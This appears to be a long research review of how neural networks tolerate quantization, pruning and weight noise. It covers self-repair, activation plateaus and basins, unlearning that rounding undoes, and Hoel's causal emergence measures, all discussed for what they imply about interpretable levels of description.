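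Which borderline decisions change under quantization depends partly on chance. *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (2026) found that 8-bit image classifiers that kept their accuracy still changed 2.4 to 4.1 percent of their decisions. Some quantization methods set their step sizes using a few sample inputs, and two versions of a classifier quantized with different samples disagreed with each other about as often. However, *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) found that when models that call software tools were quantized, almost all of their errors were ones the original models already made occasionally.

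Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) asked the same question about pruning in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*. They trained 30 image classifiers at each level of pruning, on photographs from 1,000 classes. Removing 90 percent of the weights during training lowered average accuracy from 76.7 to 72.6 percent, but accuracy on 637 classes changed by significantly more or less than the average. The most common answer of the 30 pruned networks differed from that of 30 unpruned ones on 5,136 test images, about 10 percent of the total.

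"What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?" concludes that pruning mainly harms performance on rare and atypical examples. The images on which pruning changed the networks' most common answer were certainly harder, since unpruned networks got only 40 percent of them right. But many were also ambiguous. In a sample that people examined, 59 percent showed several objects and 20 percent had a wrong or inadequate label. Storing the weights in 16 bits also changed the most common answer on 2,019 images, slightly more than pruning 30 percent of the weights did. So the answers on many of these images would probably differ between any two groups of networks. Pruning 90 percent of the weights does change more answers than such a comparison would, but pruning 30 or 50 percent changes hardly any more.

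### Weights that a model can't lose

A network that tolerates small changes almost everywhere can still depend heavily on one weight. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found that deleting a single weight, which they call a super weight, can destroy a language model's ability to write text. Llama-7B has one in an early MLP. Deleting thousands of other unusual weights, some of them larger, does little harm, according to a summary by Apple, where members of the team worked. The super weight produces one enormous activation, which the residual stream carries through all the later layers. This activation makes very common words such as "the" less probable. Without the super weight, these words become more probable and meaningful words less so.

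Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) repeated the experiment in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*. Deleting the published super weights severely degraded all five models they tried. In OLMo-1B, two deletions raised perplexity from 13 to 47,951. In five other models, they deleted only the two largest weights, which had no effect, and they conclude that the phenomenon isn't universal. However, Yu's team finds super weights by the activations they produce rather than by their size, so these five models may well have super weights that Subramanian and colleagues missed.

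The apparent damage also depends on the measure used. In OLMo-7B, perplexity rose from 9.6 to 42,024, but accuracy on a multiple-choice science test fell only from 73 to 61 percent, where guessing would give about 25. Someone who looked only at the science test would have thought the model was somewhat worse, when in fact it could no longer write.

Less extreme versions of this unevenness seem to be common. Cui and Wang (2024), in *Cherry on Top*, found that a small subset of weights has a disproportionate influence in several model families. Some large models contain many alternative MLPs, called experts, and use only a few for each token. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports that a very small number of experts are pivotal.

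A model can have super weights and still tolerate rounding, because rounding usually changes a large weight by only a small fraction, while deletion removes all of it. Super weights are also poor candidates for units of interpretation. Almost everything the model writes depends on them, so knowing that one matters doesn't explain any particular behavior. They resemble the transistors that every game needed in the processor Jonas and Kording studied.

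### Differences smaller than the grid

Research on unlearning shows that weight differences below the tolerated size can affect behavior, contrary to the second step of the argument. Unlearning means adjusting a trained model so that it no longer reproduces certain material, such as copyrighted books, without retraining it from scratch. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, tested unlearning methods designed to also preserve the model's other abilities. At full precision, the adjusted models retained an average of 21 percent of the knowledge they were supposed to lose, but after 4-bit rounding they retained 83 percent.

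Zhang and colleagues attribute this to how little unlearning changes the weights. In the rounding scheme they describe, the step is the largest weight in a group divided by 2^{N−1}, where N is the number of bits. If the largest weight is 0.08, the step is 0.01 at 4 bits and 0.000625 at 8 bits. Suppose unlearning moves a weight from 0.0312 to 0.0318. At 4 bits both values round to 0.03, which erases the change, but at 8 bits they round to different values.

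The original and adjusted models are therefore nearly identical on the 4-bit grid, although they behave very differently on the material in question. Each adjustment is tiny, but a great many of them act together. A test of general ability would show little difference between the two models.

Later unlearning methods hold up better under rounding. The method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) mostly survives 4-bit rounding, which raised two of its four scores for remembered material by 4.7 and 9.4 points and lowered the other two. All four stayed well below the original model's scores. Unlearning can therefore depend on differences small enough for rounding to erase, but it doesn't have to. More generally, some behaviors absent from a full-precision model can appear after rounding, so a safety test of one version doesn't cover the other.

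### How training changes tolerance

Kumar and colleagues also rounded models after training and measured how much the loss rose. Their results fit the formula

δ = C·(D^a / N^b)·e^{−P/c}

where D is the number of training tokens, N the number of weights, P the number of bits after rounding, and the rest are positive constants. The exponents a and b are similar, so the damage depends mainly on tokens per weight. If both were ½, training the same model on four times as much data would double the damage from rounding. Past some point, more data would even make the rounded model worse. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a model trained on more data packs more information into its weights, so that changing them does more harm.

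This explanation would support the argument from weight noise, because tolerance would then measure how much detail a network has learned. But Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, found that the apparent effect of the amount of data came mostly from changes in the learning rate. The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each training step, and developers usually lower it toward the end. SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights, kept a roughly constant learning rate for about 10 trillion tokens. For most of that period, the damage from 4-bit rounding barely changed, and it rose sharply only when the learning rate began to fall.

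Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues then trained their own model with 160 million weights and lowered the learning rate after different amounts of data, from about 10 billion to 100 billion tokens. The damage from rounding was about the same each time. In a model with 70 million weights, the damage still grew slowly with more data, so Kumar and colleagues may have been partly right. Their models had up to 1.7 billion weights and were trained on at most 26 billion tokens, while the later study also covers released models with up to 32 billion weights, trained on up to 15 trillion tokens.

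A model's tolerance of rounding partly reflects how developers trained it, so it is an imperfect guide to the right level of description. Averaging the weights of several trained copies of a model produced one that rounding harmed less than any of the copies, and higher learning rates also reduced the damage. SmolLM3's tolerance changed abruptly in the last part of its training. Its loss also fell during this period, so the model may have been learning finer detail, but the averaging and learning-rate results are harder to explain in this way. The learning rate may also have affected Urdshals and colleagues' finding that models need finer rounding the longer they train, because the effects of a falling learning rate and a growing amount of data are hard to separate within one training run.

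### Deleting layers and heads

An architecture already divides a network into layers, so one way to investigate what each layer does is to remove it. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) deleted one layer at a time and tested the model on math, programming and summarization. Some deletions caused sharp drops in math and programming but left the summaries about as good. The critical layers differed between tasks and between the Qwen and Mistral families. *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (2025) found that removing one or two layers can severely damage long chains of reasoning, and warns that the usual multiple-choice tests don't detect this.

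Dutta and colleagues found something similar when they removed the last few layers of a Llama 2 model. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test hardly changed, but the number of flips rose almost in proportion to the number of layers removed. Turning a text into a list of numbers, for uses such as search, needs much less of the network. *Large Language Models Are Overparameterized Text Encoders* (2024) reports that, with retraining, models used this way did nearly as well after losing 30 to 50 percent of the original model. But the remaining layers can take over lost functions during retraining, so this result reflects both what a smaller network can learn and what the original could spare.

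A network's ability to work without a layer is weak evidence that the layer is a self-contained unit. The next layer still receives a residual stream in the usual format, containing everything the earlier layers wrote, and this design may explain much of the network's tolerance. A drop in math scores also doesn't show that the missing layer does math, because the layer may supply something that all long calculations need.

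Pruning attention heads creates the same problem, and it is probably worse. If parameter components span several heads, as Bushnaq and colleagues found, deleting one head removes parts of several components and leaves the rest of each in place.

### Whether features survive compression

If tolerance picked out the right units, we would expect the units of a good explanation to survive whenever behavior does. Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, tested this for sparse autoencoder features. Duan ran the same text through an original model and its rounded versions, read both sets of activations with the same autoencoder, and counted a feature as surviving if its two series of values had a correlation above 0.9. For Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion weights, the results were:

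| Bits | Change in perplexity | Features surviving |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | +2.6% | 99.1% |
| 7 | −5.6% | 81.3% |
| 6 | +4.0% | 51.3% |
| 5 | +17.7% | 27.7% |
| 4 | +46.1% | 12.4% |

At 6 bits, about half the features had changed noticeably, while perplexity had hardly changed. None of these features fell below a correlation of 0.5, so rounding degraded them without destroying them.

These results warrant caution for several reasons. Even before rounding, Gemma's perplexity was 459 by this method and 46 by another, and Borobia and colleagues call a similar figure for the same model anomalously high. In Pythia-70M, the other model Duan tested, perplexity had already risen by 15 percent at 6 bits, so the features and the score declined together. The rounding was also cruder than in common 4-bit formats, which probably exaggerates the losses at the bottom of the table. The share of features that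 survives also depends on the cutoff. For Pythia-70M at 6 bits, it is 80 percent with a cutoff of 0.8, 62 percent with 0.9 and 44 percent with 0.95.

The best single predictor of whether a feature survived was its peak activation. In Gemma, 92 percent of features in the top quarter by peak activation survived, compared with 5 percent in the bottom quarter. Noise is less likely to obscure a strong signal, so survival is weak evidence that a feature belongs in an explanation. Pruning small weights until perplexity was similar to the quantized model's harmed largely the same features as quantization did.

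Borobia and colleagues used a different method for pruned models. They trained a new autoencoder on each pruned model and matched its features to those of the original model's autoencoder, counting a pair as a match when each feature was the other's closest. In Gemma 2 2B, 79 percent of features had a match after Wanda pruning removed 30 percent of the weights. But when they trained two autoencoders on the same model with different random starting points, fewer than 4 percent of the features matched. Since pruning can hardly preserve features better than leaving the model unchanged, the 79 percent figure is probably high largely because the two autoencoders started from the same random numbers.

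They also found that rare features survived more often than frequent ones. In Gemma 3 1B, 76 percent of the rarest fifth of features survived deletion of the smallest 30 percent of the weights, compared with only 15 percent of the most frequent fifth. This seems to conflict with Hooker and colleagues' conclusion that pruning mainly harms rare examples. Both could be right, since an unusual input may depend on several common features, and a surviving feature may no longer have the same effect.

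Borobia and colleagues deleted features one at a time to see which ones the model's output depended on. The 100 best-preserved features mattered about as much as the 100 worst-preserved, so checking which features survive doesn't identify the important ones. Duan ran no such test and leaves to future work whether the blurred features still affect the model in the same way.

There is little evidence about other units. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) examined neurons in models quantized to 4 and 8 bits. It found that quantization changed the models' confidence little and that its effect on near-duplicate neurons varied by model. *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse* (2026) describes interpretability work on quantized models as preliminary, consisting of separate studies of isolated behaviors. It is still unknown whether whole circuits generally survive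 quantization.

A model's features can also seem intact after pruning has ruined its behavior, because a dictionary of features can fit a broken model's activations almost as well as a working model's. Borobia and colleagues applied an autoencoder made for the original Gemma 3 1B to a version pruned with Wanda to remove half its weights. The share of variation in the activations that the autoencoder missed rose only from 1.1 to 2.4 percent, but the model's perplexity rose from 64 to 34,020, which means it could no longer predict text.

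## Why tolerating errors differs from correcting them

A compressed network can keep its score either because rounding errors die out inside it or because they reach the output but are too small to change the answer. The network corrects errors only in the first case, where it returns a disturbed state to its intended value before the error spreads. In digital circuits, error correction justifies inferring causal closure from error tolerance. That inference is much weaker for a network that only tolerates errors.

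### Noise margins

MIT OpenCourseWare's *The Digital Abstraction* (2017), a set of course notes, begins with a circuit that doesn't correct errors. The circuit represents the brightness of each point in an image as a voltage between 0 and 1, and passes the image through a row of blocks that copy or invert the voltage, each with a slight error. Every voltage in the range stands for some brightness, so a slightly wrong voltage is also the correct voltage for a slightly different image, and later blocks can't detect the error. The errors add up and blur the image.

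Digital circuits avoid this by using only two ranges of voltage and by holding outputs to a stricter standard than inputs. The Texas Instruments datasheet *SNx400, SNx4LS00, and SNx4S00 Quadruple 2-Input Positive-NAND Gates* (1983) lists the limits for a basic NAND gate in TTL, a family of logic chips. The gate's output is at most 0.4 V when low and at least 2.4 V when high, but its inputs count as low up to 0.8 V and as high from 2 V. The difference, 0.4 V in both cases, is the noise margin.

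Suppose a gate outputs 0.4 V and noise adds 0.3 V. If the next gate is an inverter, it receives 0.7 V, which still counts as low, and outputs at least 2.4 V. If noise then subtracts 0.3 V, a second inverter receives at least 2.1 V, which still counts as high, and outputs at most 0.4 V again. The error is therefore no larger after a thousand gates than after one, whereas in a row of blocks that copy their input voltage, the same noise could add up to 3 V after ten.

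The bits are therefore causally closed, meaning that the next bit depends only on the current bits. Whether a gate receives 0.1 V or 0.7 V, its output falls in the same range. This holds as long as the noise stays within the margin. If the input is between 0.8 and 2 V, the gate might output anything.

To correct errors, a gate must amplify differences in the middle of its input range and compress them at the ends. While its input crosses the 1.2 V between 0.8 and 2 V, its output must cross the 2 V between 0.4 and 2.4 V, so it must amplify by a factor of at least 1.67 on average in that range. Linear parts such as resistors can't both amplify and compress. A simple gate built only from diodes and resistors tolerates some noise but doesn't correct it. One such gate works well enough, but the signal weakens at every stage, so engineers can't easily chain many together.

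### Neither property implies the other

A network could have two activations, a and b, and answer "yes" when a − b is positive. If its inputs always produce either a = 1 and b = 0 or the reverse, we could replace the weight on a with any positive number and the weight on b with any negative number without changing any answer. The network therefore tolerates a lot of weight noise. But the layer's mean activation doesn't predict the answer, because it is 0.5 in both cases.

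The mean was a poor choice and a − b would have worked, but the network's tolerance of errors didn't help us choose between them. Some tolerant networks also have no coarser level to find. One example is a network with 50 layers that each rotate a pair of activations by a fixed angle, with the final pair as the output. If weight errors make every rotation wrong by 0.1 degrees in the same direction, the output is wrong by 5 degrees, or about 9 percent of its length. But rotation preserves the distance between any two states, so every difference between states reaches the output, and a description that merges two states will get the output wrong for at least one of them.

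The reverse can also happen. The program with the line c = a + b, mentioned earlier, is closed with respect to the hardware. If we change one instruction from add to subtract, 3 and 4 give −1 instead of 7, and everything that uses c goes wrong. The altered program is still closed, because c still depends only on a and b.

The chip also stores its instructions as voltages, so 0.3 V of noise can't turn an add into a subtract. But if larger noise flips a bit, the gates restore the wrong value just as reliably.

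People disagree about whether brains have a comparable separation of software from hardware. Some argue that molecular details affect when neurons fire, so a description of firing alone leaves out some of what determines later firing. Others suspect that most of these details are noise, which the brain's redundancy absorbs.

### Redundant parts

A network can also tolerate damage because another part does the same job as the damaged one. Suppose its output is the larger of two activations, both equal to 1. Removing either one leaves the output at 1, but removing both reduces it to zero. Someone who tested the parts one at a time would conclude that neither mattered.

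The best-studied case is in GPT-2 small. Given a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone, the model should continue with "Mary". Three attention heads, called name movers, help write the correct name to the output. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured the margin between the two names' logits (the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities). The margin was 2.57, and removing all three name movers changed it by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensated. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

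Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can look the same as an irrelevant head if one only measures heads individually in the intact model. Their method therefore measures the effect of removing each head with and without the name movers present, and ranks heads by how much the effect grows when the name movers are gone. It ranked a known backup above another randomly chosen head 94 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the best method that used only the intact model. When they replaced the name movers in this test with other trios of heads whose removal did similar damage, the known backups ranked no higher than chance.

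But the researcher first has to know which heads are the name movers. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which make 10,296 pairs and 487,344 trios, so testing every combination soon becomes impractical even in this very small model. A network that tolerates the deletion of any one head could still be affected in almost any way by the deletion of several together.

### Self-repair and counterweights

Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair, which sounds like error correction. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) replaced a head's output with its output on unrelated text and measured how far the correct token's logit fell. They then compared that drop with the head's direct contribution to the logit. If the head contributed 0.5 and the logit fell by only 0.2, the other parts of the model repaired 0.3.

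Researchers found self-repair for many heads in the later layers of several model families, but it was partial and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the model did better without the head. Possibly 30 percent of the repair came from normalization, a step that divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so normalization divides by a smaller number and scales up everything that remains. This happens whether or not the removed head was useful.

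Another source of self-repair is attention heads that counteract the rest of the network. Two heads in GPT-2 small lower the scores of names that the model is about to predict. When the name movers are removed, these two heads suppress less. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39 percent of the self-repair in the name task to this effect.

A fixed response of this kind can look like an inactive backup. Suppose a main part contributes m to the output and a second part contributes 1 − m/3. In the intact network m is 3, so the second part contributes nothing, and removing it alone has no effect. If we remove the main part, the second contributes 1, and the output falls by 2 instead of 3. If we remove both, it falls by 3. The second part seems to switch on and repair a third of the damage, but it follows the same rule whether or not the main part is present.

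Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that much of self-repair works like this. They studied four models with 7 to 9 billion weights that judged whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. They gradually weakened and reversed the signal in those neurons and measured how the contributions of later parts changed. If a part switches on when the signal disappears, its contribution should stay level and then rise, whereas if it has a fixed proportional response, its contribution should follow a straight line.

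For most of the parts, the response followed a straight line as signal strength changed. Of 81 later directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those opposed the main neurons. Lines fitted to three signal strengths predicted the results at two others with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model. The weights alone also partly predicted the slopes. The lines hold only within the range of natural activations. Ahmad and colleagues also chose directions whose weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so the 52 may not be typical. But seven of the ten heads they could test in GPT-2 small's name task also followed lines, and all seven were counterweights.

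A logic gate removes small errors completely, but the second part in the example only shrinks each error in m by a third, so two-thirds of even the smallest error reaches the output.

The most recent experiments extend self-repair to weight noise. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) rounded selected heads in Pythia-410M to 4 bits, using deliberately poor settings, and found that other parts partly compensated. Deleting ten heads from the larger GPT-2 XL produced a total repair of 0.97 logits, of which 0.51 came from parts other than the deleted heads and the known suppressing heads. With twenty or more heads deleted, these other parts contributed at least twice as much as the suppressing heads. Copy suppression therefore doesn't explain all of the repair. However, the other parts include every remaining head and MLP, so they could easily contain further counterweights.

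### Plateaus around real activations

Superposition gives a theoretical reason to expect error correction in language models, because each active feature also slightly activates others. Researchers call this interference. In the pentagon network, for example, turning on the first input sends 0.447 to each of the two neighboring outputs, and the negative constant b cancels it. This works only for absent features. If we shrink h by 10 percent, the absent outputs stay at zero, but the first output falls from 1 to about 0.86, so the error in the active feature grows to about 14 percent.

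*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) describes a theoretical argument by Hänni and colleagues (2024) that a network computing with features in superposition must suppress the noise from interference while preserving the features. Otherwise the interference could build up from layer to layer, as errors do in a row of copying blocks.

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, tested a consequence of this theory. They took an activation vector from an early layer of GPT-2 small and rotated it in a random direction by larger and larger angles. The KL divergence between the original and new output probabilities barely changed until about 40 degrees, and they call this flat region an activation plateau. When they started instead from artificial activations, drawn at random with the same mean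 and covariance as real ones, the divergence rose immediately. They warn that this result may have a trivial explanation, which is that GPT-2 behaves strangely on activations it never normally produces.

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, moved gradually from one real activation to another. In one example, they used two prompts about a house at the end of a street, one ending in "was very" and the other in "was in", and replaced the first prompt's activation after the first layer with mixtures of the two prompts' activations. The model's final activations hardly changed at first, then switched abruptly, then hardly changed again. Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated passages, the switch was sharper in larger models and after more training, while in untrained models the final activations changed almost steadily. Hundreds or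 thousands of gates inside the MLPs changed sign along a path that seemed to cross only one boundary, so the stable regions are evidently much coarser than the on-off pattern of the neurons. Gemma was an exception in these tests, although Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim later found plateaus in Gemma-2-9B.

The curve for unrelated prompts is flat, then steep, then flat, like a logic gate's response to voltage. This similarity does not establish that the stable regions are the network's equivalent of bits, because Janiak and colleagues defined the regions by the model's final activations. Two early activations belong to the same region if they lead to nearly the same result, so the regions come close to the unhelpful closed description from earlier, "the output that will result". They could exist even if nothing corrected errors along the way.

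### Whether later layers remove the disturbance

The residual stream makes error correction harder than in a circuit. A gate produces a fresh voltage, so it can remove an error by not responding to it. A transformer layer only adds to the stream, so a small disturbance it doesn't respond to is still there for the next layer, and new errors can add to it until their sum crosses a threshold. To correct the error, some layer has to cancel it by writing its opposite into the stream. Activations also usually grow from layer to layer, so an early disturbance can become relatively small without being removed.

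Experiments that locate the source of plateaus don't fully settle whether a network corrects small errors or only tolerates them. *Activation plateaus* (Shinkle and Heimersheim, 2025) reports that plateaus in GPT-2 Large disappeared completely when the MLP outputs were held fixed while the activations were disturbed, but remained when the attention outputs were held fixed. The MLPs are clearly responsible, but they could produce a plateau either by cancelling small disturbances or by responding only to large ones.

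*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2025) reports that adjacent layers systematically counteract each other's contributions to the residual stream in five of seven major open models. This could be error correction, but a layer that always subtracted a fixed share of the previous layer's output, whether or not that output contained an error, would also fit this finding.

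*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence so far that layers actively move unusual activations. The team inserted artificial activations into Llama, OLMo and Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion weights. Natural activations generally get longer from layer to layer, but artificial ones that resembled them statistically often got shorter, which can only happen if layers add output that partly cancels them. After several more layers, the artificial activations grew at nearly the natural rate, as if they had moved into a more normal region.

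Finlayson and colleagues also measured how much a group of layers stretches or compresses the space of activations. Between two natural activations, they usually found a barrier where the space is stretched, with compression on either side, again as a gate does with voltages. Pairs of artificial activations had no such barrier, and barrier height distinguished the two kinds of pair almost perfectly. The basins that these barriers separate can correspond to behavior. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, refusals fell into one basin and compliant answers into another, and moving the activation at a single token into the refusal basin made the model refuse a harmless request.

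These results make some form of error correction plausible, but they don't show that the layers restore the right value. An artificial activation has no intended value to return to, so researchers can observe only that it becomes more normal. A direct test would disturb a natural activation and check whether it returned to its own basin and then stayed close to its undisturbed course. There was also usually a barrier between randomly chosen natural activations, which suggests very many basins, whereas a gate has only two. Even if every basin were a reliable macro state, researchers would still have to work out what each one represented.

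### Error correction as a guide to features

If a network suppresses noise but preserves features, its pattern of tolerance might reveal which directions are features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim looked for this in six language models with 1.7 to 9 billion weights. They pushed an early activation in one direction, in another, and in mixtures of the two, and recorded how large a push it took to change a late layer by a set amount. If u and v are the parts of that push along the two directions, and u₀ and v₀ are the pushes needed along each direction alone, the results fit the curve

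(u/u₀)^p + (v/v₀)^p = 1

After we adjust for the two directions' different sensitivities, if p is 2, the network responds to mixtures as readily as to the original directions, so neither direction is special. If p is larger, mixtures need a larger push than either direction alone. As p approaches infinity, the two directions' thresholds become independent, and the push needed for an even mixture approaches 41 percent more than for either direction alone.

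In Gemma-2-9B, the median p was 2.30 for directions that stood for a recognizable contrast, such as male and female or rich and poor. It was 2.19 for frequently active sparse autoencoder features and 2.16 for directions found by searching for large effects on later layers. It was close to 2 for three comparison sets that the researchers didn't expect to be features, at 2.02 for random directions, 2.02 for differences between random activations, and 1.97 for the main statistical directions of variation. The contrast directions stayed above 2 in all six models and when the researchers changed the layers or the measure of change.

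The effect is real but small. With p at 2.3, an even mixture needs a push only about 5 percent larger than a single direction does. In a toy network built to remove noise, where the true features are known, p was between 3 and 3.4, so the push must be 12 to 15 percent larger. Rotating the directions away from the true features lowered p toward 2, so the low values in language models may partly reflect imperfect guesses about the models' features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also acknowledge that plateaus might come from general robustness, or from a mechanism that returns activations to a curved surface on which natural ones lie. With such a mechanism, the network could correct errors without a fixed set of feature directions.

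*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) built artificial activations from sparse autoencoder features, matching real activations in the number of active features and the relationships between them. The artificial activations lacked the plateaus that real ones have. The autoencoder's dictionary may have contained the wrong features, or the artificial activations may have combined the right ones unrealistically. In either case, a list of active features evidently left out something that the network's tolerance of errors depends on.

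Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also tried to find features by searching for directions with the highest p. They tentatively concluded that this doesn't work by itself, because the search found directions that scored well but didn't otherwise behave like features.

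## Causal emergence scores and what they say about neural networks

Many levels of description satisfy closure, from the full state of a system to the constant map, and closure does not rank them. A score that did would be more useful to someone choosing units, and the neuroscientist Erik Hoel has developed the best-known candidates. Hoel uses the term causal emergence for cases where a coarser description of a system scores higher on a measure of causal strength than a finer one. The idea is close to error correction, because groups of states may be quite predictable even when noise makes individual states unpredictable.

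### Effective information

Hoel's original theory uses a measure called effective information. To compute it, one sets a system to each of its n states equally often and records which state comes next. Effective information is the mutual information between the state one chose and the state that followed:

EI = H(E) − (1/n) Σ_s H(E | s)

Here E is the next state and H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. H(E | s) is the uncertainty about the next state when the system is known to have started in state s, and H(E) is the uncertainty when the starting state is unknown.

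The same quantity splits into two parts:

determinism = 1 − [(1/n) Σ_s H(E | s)] / log₂ n

degeneracy = 1 − H(E) / log₂ n

EI = log₂ n · (determinism − degeneracy)

Determinism is 1 if every state has only one possible successor, and 0 if the next state is completely random. Degeneracy is 1 if every state leads to the same successor, which makes it impossible to infer the cause from the effect. It is 0 if all possible next states are equally likely overall.

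*A primer on causal emergence*, a post in Hoel's newsletter The Intrinsic Perspective, gives the example of a faulty light switch. The bulb lights 80 percent of the time when the switch is up and never when it is down. Flipping the switch at random gives an effective information of 0.61 bits, with a determinism of 0.64 and a degeneracy of 0.03. A working switch would score 1 bit, and a dial with 256 positions, each with a different brightness, would score 8.

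### A coarse description that scores higher

The standard example comes from *When the map is better than the territory* (Hoel, 2016). A Markov chain has eight states. Each of the first seven moves to any of those seven with equal probability, and the eighth always returns to itself. If we start the chain in each state equally often, all eight next states are equally likely, so the entropy of the next state, H(E), is 3 bits. Once the starting state is known, the entropy is log₂ 7, or 2.81 bits, for the first seven states and zero for the eighth, which averages 2.46 bits. The effective information is therefore 3 − 2.46 = 0.54 bits.

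Now we group the first seven states into a block A and call the eighth state B. Each block always leads to itself. Setting the chain to each block half the time gives 1 bit, so the coarse description scores higher than the full one. The difference grows with the size of the chain. With 1,000 states arranged the same way, the full description scores only about 0.01 bits, while the two-block description still scores 1 bit.

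A coarse description can score higher than the full one even when a network has no noise. Hoel describes a deterministic network of six AND gates, each of which turns on only if both of its inputs are on. Many of the network's 64 states lead to the same successor, so the full description has a degeneracy of 0.59 and scores 2.43 bits. The best coarse description has no degeneracy and scores 3 bits.

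Hoel explains these results through Claude Shannon's theory of communication. A noisy channel's capacity is the most information it can carry per use, and a sender reaches it by choosing suitable input signals. Sending messages through the chain with all eight states as symbols would produce many errors. Using only A and B gives the sender fewer symbols, but each one arrives intact. Hoel regards a coarse-graining as this kind of code, applied to causes and effects.

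Unlike closure, effective information rules out the constant map, which scores zero because it has only one state. It also doesn't automatically give the full description the highest score.

### Whether the comparison is fair

In the 2017 blog post *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson objects that Hoel's result comes from changing the starting probabilities between the two calculations, which he calls "a normalization issue". If all eight states are equally likely, A has a probability of 7/8, but the block calculation gives it 1/2. The next table shows the score of each description, in bits, under both sets of starting probabilities.

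| Starting probabilities | Eight states | Two blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Every state equally likely | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Both blocks equally likely | 1 | 1 |

The two descriptions score the same with either choice. More generally, Aaronson points out that anyone who knows the exact state can work out the block, so the exact state is never less informative when the starting probabilities match.

In the Intrinsic Perspective post, Hoel replies that matching the probabilities makes no sense for most experiments. To measure how a light switch affects a bulb, we flip the switch up half the time and down half the time, without counting how many arrangements of atoms correspond to each position and weighting the positions accordingly. Hoel concedes that no one has proved that effective information is the only correct measure of causal strength.

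The reply is reasonable for a switch, because we already know that its position is the right variable to randomize. But when we are still looking for the right variable, giving equal weight to each value of a candidate means using different starting probabilities for each candidate. The candidates also predict different things. In the eight-state chain, the full description has to predict which of eight states comes next, while the coarse one only has to predict which of two blocks. Similarly, a forecaster who predicts only whether it will rain will be right more often than one who predicts how many millimeters will fall, but doesn't necessarily understand the weather better.

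Comolatti and Hoel (2022), in *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation*, tried to show that causal emergence isn't specific to effective information. They applied a dozen measures of causal strength from philosophy, psychology, statistics and other fields to a chain with 16 states in two groups of eight. The chain always jumps from one group to the other, and where it lands within the group can be more or less random. They set the starting probabilities in three ways: all states equally likely, the frequencies at which the chain visits them by itself, and small changes to the present state. Every measure was higher for the two groups than for the 16 states in at least some settings.

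Comolatti and Hoel attribute this agreement to a shared basis, since nearly all the measures combine how sufficient a cause is for its effect with how necessary it is. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if the dozen measures were independent. The model also has an ideal coarse description built in, because the two groups alternate perfectly however noisy the 16 states are. Causal emergence was absent only for the overall effective information with the chain's natural frequencies, where the starting probabilities match and Aaronson's argument applies.

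In *Causal emergence from effective information*, Dewhurst (2021) questions whether causal emergence is either causal or emergent, and argues that it concerns our knowledge of a system rather than the system itself. This matters less for interpretability than for metaphysics, because researchers who want to understand a network would be satisfied with a score that found the most informative description, whether or not the coarse variables had causal powers of their own.

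### Causal emergence 2.0

*Causal Emergence 2.0* (Hoel, 2025) revises the theory. The new score omits the factor log₂ n, so it equals determinism minus degeneracy and lies between 0 and 1. In the eight-state chain, the full description scores 0.18 and the two-block description scores 1.

Some systems show causal emergence under the revised theory but not under the old one. Suppose a Markov chain has eight states in two blocks of four, and it moves at random within whichever block it starts in. The effective information is 1 bit for the full description (3 − 2) and also 1 bit for the blocks, so the old theory gives no causal emergence. The new score is 1/3 for the full description and 1 for the blocks.

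Hoel also gives up the idea that a system has one best level. The new method starts from the full description, merges states step by step, and credits each description along this path with the score it adds. Causal emergence is the total gain along the path, which ends at the highest-scoring description, or at the one with the least merging if several tie. The entropy of the gains measures how evenly they are spread across the steps. For two similar eight-state chains, the entropy was 2.07 bits for the one with intermediate structure and 1.67 bits for the one without.

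According to Hoel, the new theory no longer depends on treating all states of a description as equally likely. This is true, but dropping that assumption changes what the result means. If we give the two descriptions of the eight-state chain matching probabilities, with a weight of 7/8 on block A, both carry 0.54 bits about the next state. The full description can carry at most 3 bits and the coarse one at most 1, so their scores are 0.18 and 0.54. The coarse description scores 0.36 higher because it uses a larger share of its capacity, even though it carries no more information.

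A single path covers only a few of the possible descriptions. *Engineering Emergence* (Jansma and Hoel, 2025) extends the theory to every way of dividing the states into blocks, of which there are 4,140 for eight states. Each description is credited only with the amount by which its score exceeds the highest score among the finer descriptions whose blocks can be merged to produce it. This leaves a much smaller set of descriptions with any credit.

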